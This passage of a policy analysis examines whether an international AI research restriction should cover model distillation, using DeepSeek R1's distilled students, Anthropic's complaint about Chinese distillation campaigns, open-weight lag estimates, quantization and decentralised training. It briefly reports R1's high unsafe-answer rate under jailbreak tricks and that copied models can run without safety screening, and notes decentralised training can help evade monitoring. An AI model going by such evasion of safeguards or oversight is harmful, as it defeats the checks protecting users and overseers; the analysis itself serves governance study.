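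The choice of method mattered more in Liang and colleagues' study because their specialists had diverged a lot from the general model. Combining parameters recovered at most 42.3% of the specialists' average gain, while the best earlier distillation method recovered 79.8% and their own recovered 97.0%. Simpler methods may be enough where specialists have changed less. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which combining parameters recovered most of the gains, and well-tuned training on a fixed set of the teachers' answers matched on-policy distillation.

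The increase from 79.8% to 97.0% is a reasonable measure of what distillation research contributed, since the specialists were the same in both cases. It raised the student's average score by 0.6 points. A frontier-raising clause could cover such an improvement at a leading company, but one with a sensible margin would probably exclude it.

### Methods designed to pass the teacher

Some researchers have changed distillation so that the student does not stop at the teacher's level. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning moved each specialist's probabilities away from those of the general model. Ordinary distillation moves the student the same distance. Their method continues in the same direction, aiming for:

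log q = log p + (λ − 1)(log p − log r)

Here q is the student's probability for an answer, p the specialist's and r the general model's. When λ is 1, the last term disappears, leaving ordinary distillation. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the probability of some answer from 20% to 40%. With λ at 1.5, the student's target is 0.4 × √2, or about 57%, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

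Yang and colleagues merged specialist models for mathematics and coding into a student with 4 billion parameters. Of the methods they tested, only theirs produced a student that consistently beat all the specialists across four mathematics benchmarks and three coding benchmarks. The student passed its teachers because of the distillation method itself, so this is the best evidence against a blanket exemption for distillation. It doesn't show that the method would work on a leading company's best model, because a 4-billion-parameter model has a lot of room to improve. The specialists might also have reached the same level with more reinforcement learning.

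Another approach is to add a second source of grades. Xiaomi trained a later model, MiMo-V2.5, by combining the teacher's grades with a reward for the final outcome, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). The reward allows the student to surpass any single teacher, so an assessor should treat the work as research on reinforcement learning even if the developer calls it distillation.

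### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are versions of the same model. Yang and colleagues mention several recent studies in which the teacher can refer to extra text and the student learns to manage without it. For example, a model might answer questions about a company's products well when given the manual. After self-distillation, it could answer them from memory. The student's gain came from the manual, and anyone with the manual and the original model could already get answers of that quality, so the frontier has hardly moved.

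Developers also use self-distillation to stop a model from losing old skills while it learns new ones. Liang and colleagues did this by using a frozen copy of their student as an extra teacher to keep the student near its starting point. They did not rely on the copy for correct answers.

Wang and colleagues tried something similar with a student that had learned school mathematics from a specialist and become worse at competition problems. They added coding prompts on which the original model acted as teacher. The student's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose by 6.7 points to 67.5%, compared with 65.8% for the original model. The AIME has 30 problems and the student tried each one eight times, so its lead over the original model is four correct answers out of 240, which could easily be luck.

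Boix-Adserà cites work suggesting that distillation favours solutions that hold up better on new data. If so, a distilled model could sometimes outperform the original. A drafter should therefore not rule out self-distillation raising the frontier, but the measured gains here are too small to justify restricting all research on it.

### Cycles of reinforcement learning and distillation

A developer can train a new set of specialists from a merged student, then merge those specialists into another student. If each round improved on the last, distillation would be part of a process that kept raising the frontier.

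Ma and colleagues tried a second round on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with new specialists in mathematics and in following instructions. On their scale, where 1 is the average level of the first specialists, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.937 to 1.030, and distillation then lowered it to 0.986. The second merged student was better than the first and beat the first-round specialists on two of the five tests, but on average it was still slightly worse than those specialists.

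The second set of specialists therefore scored highest in the cycle, 3% above the first on this scale. Reinforcement learning produced the gain, and distillation lost almost half of it. Distillation may still have helped by giving the new specialists a stronger all-round model to start from. Testing this would require continuing to train the first specialists for just as long without merging them, and Ma and colleagues report no such comparison. One extra round on a single model is also weak evidence about whether the gains would continue or fade.

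A frontier-raising agreement can deal with most of this by restricting advances in reinforcement learning, which it has reason to do anyway. But if it allowed developers to keep using known reinforcement learning methods, they could run these cycles without new research. The agreement would then depend on its training compute limits to stop the cycles.

### Cheaper students and more attempts

A student that is slightly worse than its teacher can be more useful if it costs much less to run. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem half the time, and a student solves it 40% of the time at a quarter of the cost. The student can make four attempts for the price of one by the teacher. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. This helps only if someone can tell which answer is right, for example by checking a proof with a computer or running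 tests on a program.

Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They distilled a model with 32 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, using mostly school mathematics problems, plus harder and more varied material that made up 10% of the data. They counted how many AIME problems each model solved at least once in eight tries. The student matched the teacher, solving 26 of 30 problems from 2024 and 25 of 30 from 2025. A model with a quarter of the parameters needs roughly a quarter of the compute for each token, so the student would probably have done better than the teacher with equal compute, although Wang and colleagues did not make that comparison.

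Whether distillation raises the frontier depends on how the agreement measures the frontier. If assessors give each model as many attempts as it can use, the teacher sets the frontier and distillation doesn't raise it. If they compare what models achieve with a fixed amount of inference compute, the student raises it. Most benchmarks allow one or a few attempts and ignore how much compute each model uses, so they would miss this improvement.

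The same saving applies when AI models do research. A company that replaced its research agents with distilled student models at a quarter of the cost could run four times as many. Those agents might discover better training methods, in which case distillation would have raised the frontier indirectly. None of the studies described here measured such an effect. The gain in research would be less than fourfold if the agents had to wait for computing power to run their experiments, or if the work needed the best model's judgement.

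A clause that covered effects this indirect would also have to cover faster chips, better software for running models and anything else that makes research cheaper. Restricting the research the agents do would be simpler, because the number of agents a company can afford matters much less if they may not work on restricted research.

### When the definition can exempt distillation research

A frontier-raising definition can safely exempt a distillation project that meets the following conditions:

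- **One fixed teacher.** The project does not merge specialists, and nobody improves the teacher along the way.
- **A smaller student.** The student has fewer parameters than its teacher, because larger students sometimes beat small teachers.
- **No signal beyond the teacher.** The project does not reward correct answers or push the student past the teacher's probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did.
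- **No further training loop.** The student does not become the starting point for more reinforcement learning or for a new set of specialists.
- **A teacher within the cap.** This condition is necessary only if the frontier means the best model anyone may still train. It also has to apply to any earlier model from which the teacher learned. Otherwise a developer could pass on the abilities of a much larger model in two steps.

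The university group in the previous section would qualify because it uses a single teacher model from below the cap. It would need to keep its student models smaller than the teacher. Once it had published them, it could not promise that nobody else would train them further, so the agreement would have to apply the condition on further training to whoever did that training.

A more serious weakness is that a method developed under these conditions can work outside them. Ma and colleagues built their merging method by extending on-policy distillation from one teacher to several. The university group's whole project is choosing what to train on, which is also one step in Liang and colleagues' recipe, where they keep the questions that a specialist model answers better than the general model does. The group could therefore meet every condition and still publish something that helps a leading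 company merge its specialist models.

A drafter can probably accept this gap. Liang and colleagues' complete recipe, which includes several improvements besides the choice of questions, scored only 0.6 points higher than the best earlier method. The larger gains came from training the specialists, and the agreement can restrict research on that directly. Closing the gap completely would mean restricting almost all distillation research, including ordinary work on making models cheaper to run. Methods like Yang and colleagues' are a better target because they are designed to produce a student better than its teachers.

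## Testing distillation against the diffusion-focused definition

A student model slightly weaker than its teacher can usually pass a frontier-raising test, but that gap makes no difference under a diffusion-focused definition. Developers distil models largely to make existing capabilities cheaper, so better distillation methods are the clearest case of research that a diffusion-focused definition would restrict and a frontier-raising one would mostly allow.

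Even so, the size of the saving depends on which earlier training runs an assessor counts. There is also little public evidence on how much distillation has helped real companies catch up.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller student models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company built up about 800,000 examples while training R1. About 600,000 were worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. An intermediate version of R1 had answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation.

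DeepSeek then trained Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which had already been published, on the same examples, going through the data two or three times. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models, although it thought this could improve them substantially.

For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for over 10,000 steps and without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a first attempt. AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

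| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
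| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on every test, by 2.7 points on MATH-500 and 25.6 on AIME. It scored 3 to 9 points below its teacher, as the theory of imitation predicts. The 7-billion-parameter student also beat the much larger reinforcement-learning model at mathematics, but was worse at science and programming.

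The smallest student beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on both mathematics tests but was far behind it on the other two tests. A student can therefore pick up one of its teacher's skills without the rest, so a diffusion-focused clause has to name the capability it protects.

These scores are now out of date. A table published by Epoch AI shows that by July 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG had reached 74% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

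The comparison with reinforcement learning is also out of date. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), the same Qwen model, trained on only 920 old AIME problems with R1's solutions, outperformed DAPO and two other models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports averages of 93.6% for DAPO and 91.4% for DeepSeek's student on its reasoning tests. Which method does better seems to depend on the tests. For the diffusion-focused definition, the cost of getting a student to this level matters more than whether another method can do slightly better.

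### What the training cost

At six operations per parameter for each token, a run with 32 billion parameters, about 4 billion tokens and two passes comes to:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The dataset had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, for a total closer to 4.3 billion tokens. Three passes over it would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Either compute estimate is well below 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts in the MIRI draft.

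Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under that draft, would take about 27 hours to reach the smaller figure at their theoretical top speed. Real training runs are slower. At 40% of top speed, the job would take nearly three days and cost around $2,700, at an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour.

Reinforcement learning on the same model probably took several times as much compute. With the settings DeepSeek reports, each step used 512 answers, so 10,000 steps used about 5 million. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, a guess based on the length of the teacher's examples, the total was about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The distilled student used roughly a quarter of that compute and scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning.

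### What the calculation leaves out

Three earlier pieces of work made the cheap run possible.

- **The teacher's training.** DeepSeek started R1 from a base model with 37 billion parameters active for each token, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or some 2,000 times the student's run, before any of the later training that taught R1 to reason.
- **The examples.** Producing them took about 5,000 hours of chip time on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The student's own run would take about 1,100 chip-hours at 40% of top speed, so the teaching material cost more than four times as much as the teaching. DeepSeek needed the examples for R1 anyway.
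- **The student's base model.** Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model to predict text. For a model of this size, 10 trillion tokens of such training (an illustrative figure) would take 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the MIRI cap.

In 2025, the next developer could download R1 and the Qwen model for free, but someone had to use at least 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training before anyone could make a copy with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

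Illustration B, the specimen diffusion-focused clause, excludes the teacher's compute but does not mention the compute used to train the student's base model. Whether that compute counts could determine whether the clause covers distillation. Suppose the listed capability were solving 70% of the AIME problems. If the base model's compute counts, the compute needed falls from at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model like R1 to about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the student. If R1 took only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this reduction is less than the halving that the clause requires, so the clause might not cover the research.

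If the compute used to train published base models is excluded, distillation reduces the compute required more than a hundredfold. R1's training beyond its base model took 147,000 chip-hours, including generating the examples, while the student's took about 1,100. A drafter who wants the clause to cover this kind of distillation should specify that the clause treats every actor as able to start from any open-weight model.

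DeepSeek's project might have escaped restriction for other reasons. Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers was already a familiar technique, so much of the work applied an existing method rather than researching a new one. DeepSeek also published R1 on the same day as the student models. Illustration B protects only capabilities that no open-weight model has, and R1 was now an open-weight model.

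Some people who could not run R1 could still run the students. R1 has 671 billion total parameters, which need about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, so running it requires a server with several AI chips. The 32-billion-parameter student needs about 32 gigabytes, or half that with stronger compression, and fits on a powerful home computer. A test based only on training compute does not measure this difference in the hardware needed to run the models.

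### The dispute over American models

R1's students learned from a teacher that their developer owned. Governments worry more about companies that learn from a competitor's model without permission.

The Anthropic complaint mentioned at the start covers three Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) counts over 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mostly sought Claude's skills in coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic argues that the companies' apparent progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, and uses this to support American export controls on chips.

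Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank on national security. A third of that would be 8 to 21 times the size of the dataset used to train R1, which CNAS puts at 6.4 billion tokens using an existing estimate. CNAS therefore overstates the difference when it says that even a third would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude".

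The split Anthropic found was also far from equal. At Lambert's average length per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 4.3 billion in its own dataset, while MiniMax's would be at least 120 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text once would take about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval and monitoring under the MIRI draft. Copying on MiniMax's scale might therefore exceed the monitoring threshold, although copying on the scale of DeepSeek's experiment stays below it.

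In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, along with the three companies in Anthropic's report. The agencies say the companies have obtained billions of tokens from these models since late 2024, and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also say it has significantly shortened development times and cut spending, though their summary gives no figures for either.

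The advisory's timeline is puzzling. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used several American models to train its R1 and V3 models. But two of the American models they list came out later, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither can have contributed to the R1 of January 2025. Perhaps the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models and have the dates slightly wrong.

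*DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and, in the last phase of that training, did not intentionally add text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. This statement does not cover the stages after base-model training, where developers do most of their distillation.

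None of the three companies had responded publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Fudan University in Shanghai replied in May with *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American companies and officials now present as theft and a threat to national security. Opinion in China varies, however. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

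### How much distillation helps followers

Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, thinks the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models is strong. But in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that other factors were "at least as important" to their progress, including the real inventiveness of Chinese researchers. She explained that distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. It mainly supplies training data, which lets a developer speed up or skip some stages, and public information does not show how much difference this makes.

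Writing in Interconnects, Lambert accepts that some Chinese companies have abused access to American models and thinks the United States should stop them. But he objects to calling this "distillation" and would call it hacking or abuse instead.

CNAS makes the most careful case for the other side. It argues that well-run companies in a very competitive market have put a lot of effort into these campaigns, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they gained nothing. It adds that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers get such data elsewhere.

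This shows that distillation is worth something, but the campaigns may have cost too little to show that it is worth a lot. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens cost $4 million. CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company could reasonably spend $4 million on even a modest improvement.

A direct measurement would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. As CNAS acknowledges, outside researchers have neither the companies' base models nor their data, and the experiment would be extremely expensive. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because software skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

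US officials have described the effect fairly cautiously. According to ASIS International, an April 2026 White House memo warned that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. A model can do well on such benchmarks and still be worse at most other work.

Distillation falls under a diffusion-focused definition if it lowers the entry cost by more than the clause allows, even if it isn't the main reason followers catch up. DeepSeek's experiment suggests that it can lower the cost that much, at least for skills that are easy to test. The uncertainty about how much of the catching up is due to distillation matters more for predicting what a restriction would achieve. If Toner is right, followers would keep closing much of the gap by other means.

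Restricting distillation could even push followers towards research that raises the frontier. Lambert reports an argument by the investor Kevin Xu that companies relying on distillation never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. If they lost access to teacher models, they might fall behind at first but become stronger competitors later. A purely diffusion-focused agreement might encourage this shift, whereas one that also restricted frontier-raising research would guard against it.

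### How far behind the followers are

The lag between the best models and their followers is easier to measure than its causes. Epoch AI estimates it by finding how long ago the leading models reached the followers' current score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates for models that anyone can download, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the British government's AI institute. The table includes these estimates, along with Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese models and for models that run on one gaming chip.

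| Followers | Skill tested | Date or period | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models | Hacking and cyber defence (British institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models | Spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Hacking and cyber defence (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
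| Chinese models | Overall | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Models that run on one gaming chip | Four general measures | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The overall lag for open-weight models was about three months in October 2025, so it has not obviously shrunk. The Chinese average is longer mainly because it goes back to 2023.

Standard tests probably make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can train models to do well on them. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* cited a test by the evaluation group METR, in which a Kimi K2 model that Moonshot released in November 2025 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about small models that run on home computers.

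Some followers have caught up with much less compute. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, a score of 148 on its overall index and estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although that compute estimate is speculative. If both estimates are right, the compute needed to reach roughly this level fell about elevenfold in that time. The US agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling several American models, including GPT-5. Distillation could explain the fall, but so could better methods or waste in the larger run.

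Training Kimi K2.5 still took nearly six times the compute allowed under the MIRI cap, and Epoch AI estimates that several other strong open-weight models took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Distillation has made follower models cheaper to train, but their developers still did large training runs. Enforcing such a cap would stop new runs of that size, though developers could still teach existing base models new skills.

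The lag in hacking matters especially for misuse. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, could attack people who had not yet received a security update. Firefox's developers publish the code for their security fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The US agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, but it is not clear whether GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from that distillation.

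A copied model can also be more dangerous than its teacher. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that copying a model reproduces its capabilities but not necessarily its safety measures. In DeepSeek's own tests, 85.9% of R1's answers were unsafe when testers used tricks designed to get round its safeguards. An additional system that screened conversations reduced the figure to 4.3%, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave that system out.

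These lags limit how long Illustration B can protect the listed capabilities, since at the current pace open-weight models would reach most of them within four to seven months. To protect a capability for longer, the agreement would have to stop developers from releasing open-weight models that have it.

### What a restriction would cost

The companies complaining about distillation also use it. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" and says leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash series from larger Gemini models. The Frontier Model Forum also cites models adapted for specialised fields such as the life sciences, and according to CNAS, OpenAI offers business customers tools for making their own distilled models.

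Many developers also distill models they do not own. Lambert writes that Nvidia distilled much of its recent Nemotron series from Chinese open-weight models, and that his own institute used both open and closed teachers for its Olmo models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* strongly criticizes Chinese practice but describes distillation in general as good for competition and for people with fewer resources.

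Ordinary users benefit from lower prices and from models that run on smaller hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given test score had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. Distillation may have contributed, as may cheaper chips, competition and other improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's gaming-chip estimate is for hardware that cost under $2,500, so a small business or school that wants to keep its data on its own machines could afford last year's best performance.

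The saving from distillation depends on the size of the student. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs almost as much computation per token as R1 and saves mainly on memory. The 14-billion student needs well under half as much computation as R1 and scored only 3 points lower on AIME than the 32-billion one.

A restriction on research would leave existing products in place. Google could keep making Flash models with its current methods. But if its larger models had a listed capability, it could not look for a method that needed half the training compute. This would be true even if Google planned to keep the student models on its own servers, because Illustration B assumes that every actor learns the method.

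Academic researchers would probably lose more than companies, which can still use methods they don't publish. A university group working on how to select a teacher model's answers may have nothing to contribute except what it publishes.

Limiting access to teacher models instead would affect a different group. Toner warns that many ways of blocking distillation would also flag legitimate customers, who send large numbers of requests just as distillers do. Lambert fears that American measures against Chinese distillation could make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models. Western academics and small companies depend heavily on these models, and he thinks widely used replacements would take more than six months to build.

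A drafter could reduce these drawbacks by allowing distillation that does not transfer the listed capabilities. DeepSeek's smallest student model learned a good deal of mathematics but remained poor at science, so a developer might choose examples that teach customer service or programming and nothing about pathogens. Assessors could then test the student for the listed capabilities. This would work best for companies that do not release their student models. It would not prevent another developer from using a published method with different examples.

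## Sorting other research and assigning it to a tier

Whoever administers a research restriction would have to judge many techniques besides distillation. Under the MIRI draft this job falls to the Research Controls division, part of the treaty's technical body, which places each restricted activity in the controlled or the prohibited tier. The draft leaves the division to work out how. It could use a procedure like this one, built on the frontier and entry-cost tests:

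1. Name the baseline. This is the best method that developers may already use, tuned as carefully as the new one.
2. Estimate the new method's gain at the largest permitted scale, which is 10²⁴ FLOP under the MIRI draft.
3. Estimate how far the method lowers the entry cost of existing capabilities, both in FLOP and in the equipment an actor would need.
4. State the uncertainty as a range, and name the experiment that would narrow it.
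5. Assign a tier under whatever rule the parties have agreed.

The examples below use a twofold threshold for both tests. A method is frontier-raising if the baseline would need at least twice the compute to match it at the cap. It is diffusing if it at least halves the entry cost. "Frontier" here means the best model anyone may train under the agreement.

### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline alone can decide the result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) gives the example of a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with the older LSTM design, but stays at a constant factor of two compared with ordinary transformers. The apparent growth involves no new discovery, because the transformer's advantage over the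 LSTM increases as the models get bigger. Assessors can avoid this distortion by making every comparison at the cap.

Comparing a method with a poorly tuned baseline also exaggerates its gain. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training algorithm, was much worse for transformers than another algorithm, Adam. A later study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found only a small difference once SGD was tuned properly.

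Assessors could catch progress that arrives in small steps by keeping a second baseline, fixed on the day of signing. They would have to test the accumulated methods together, because their savings overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the improvements from the LSTM to a modern transformer together cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold cut.

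### Why small experiments can mislead

The second step is the hardest, because most research happens at a small scale. Let f(C) be the saving at scale C, so that the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error is proportional to C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−β) with the new one. Then f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). The saving is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and grows with scale if β is larger.

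The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM follows this second pattern. Extrapolating from models of up to 29 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduces the compute needed about 77-fold at the scale of notable models from 2017, and that an early form of it does so 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their compute figure for 2023. Most later changes to the transformer that they tested reduced compute less than twofold each, and the reduction hardly varied with scale.

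Another gain that depends on scale came from a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. The old and new rules for dividing compute gave similar results at the small scales where researchers had worked out the old rule, so tests of that size would have missed the improvement.

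An assessor could make the same mistake. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and this factor grows by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute (both figures are invented). The method falls short of the twofold threshold in the laboratory, but at 10²⁴ FLOP it cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 4.7.

An assessor can also make the opposite mistake of calling an idea frontier-raising because it did well in small experiments. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many such ideas scale poorly. An idea that scales poorly might still be diffusing, though, because actors with small budgets do small runs.

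Testing at several scales helps. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's top speed, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $18,000 and a run at the cap about $1.8 million. An international body could afford either, but a test at the cap would produce the model that the restriction is meant to prevent. Testing at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and extrapolating the last hundredfold would be more sensible. This is a much shorter extrapolation than Gundlach and colleagues made, and they warn that better settings for the older methods could shrink the gaps they measured.

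### Two clear cases: the transformer and reinforcement learning

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's saving at 7.2-fold (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), using data from 103 transformers and 127 other language models. Even the low end of that interval is above the threshold. The saving also appears in small runs, so the transformer lowers entry costs as well as raising the frontier. An assessor who had tested it only on tiny models in 2017 would have reached the right verdict but greatly underestimated the effect at the cap.

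Reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason at length before answering is also frontier-raising. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That would be like raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or about two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate in the MIRI draft.

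The method probably lowers entry costs too, since a developer could reach some capabilities with a smaller pre-training run. But reasoning models cost much more to run, and the gain may depend on scale. The tenfold figure also compares reasoning models with models that had no such training. A new reinforcement learning method would have to beat existing ones, and most would probably show a much smaller gain.

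### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. According to *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the best methods can reduce a trained model from 16 bits per parameter to 4, cutting its memory use to a quarter with almost no loss of quality. The paper's method uses 2 bits per parameter and keeps 90% of the original accuracy at answering questions.

Neither test covers this quantization research. The compressed model is no better than the original, and compressing it doesn't make it cheaper to train a new one. Quantization lets people run the model on cheaper hardware, but as *QTALE* (2026) points out, it doesn't reduce the number of operations. The 2-bit method includes a short distillation stage to recover lost quality, so a blanket ban on distillation research would cover it by accident.

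Research on low-precision training is harder to classify. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that was trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit numbers, and closely matched one trained with 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit run took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so assessors would hardly need to extrapolate to the cap.

Because the MIRI draft counts low-precision operations in full, the method doesn't let a developer do more training under the cap. But a chip that handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones could finish the run in half the time. That would halve the equipment cost, which just meets the diffusion threshold.

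### Training across distant clusters

Developers normally train a large model on chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. Newer methods let distant clusters work separately and periodically exchange compressed updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods, which are classified differently: large companies can link their data centres, and volunteers can pool their chips over the internet.

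*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest volunteer run so far. Participants could join and leave freely, and each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Together they trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Meta's model on some other tests, and differences in the training data make the comparison inexact.

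By my formal measure in FLOP, this kind of training would actually raise the entry cost.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one cluster to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in compute, and that 10,000 clusters might need six times the FLOP of a single site. Decentralized training still lets more actors reach the capability, because they can combine budgets that are too small on their own. An entry-cost test that counts only FLOP misses this, so the third step also covers equipment.

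Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet in 2025 used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models, and it doubts that they will catch up this decade. This gap is less reassuring under a compute cap, because the Covenant run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost half the maximum the MIRI draft would allow. Such runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, so the next one could exceed the cap many times over. The MIRI draft restricts decentralised training methods separately because they would help people avoid monitoring, which is a better reason for restricting them than either test provides.

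For large companies, the main benefit is reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulated a cluster of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. With conventional training that adapts to failures, the cluster spent 40% of its time on useful work. Splitting the cluster into 16 semi-independent groups raised that share to 86%.

Without a cap, the largest developer could therefore do about twice as much training in the same time, which would raise the frontier. The improvement would not affect the best lawful model under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster of that size would reach the cap in under twenty minutes if each chip were as fast as an H100.

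### Training on consumer hardware

*LLMQ* (2025) presents software for training language models on gaming chips. Four RTX 4090s can train a model with 14 billion parameters at 7,800 tokens a second. At that speed, they would take about six months to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring in the MIRI draft.

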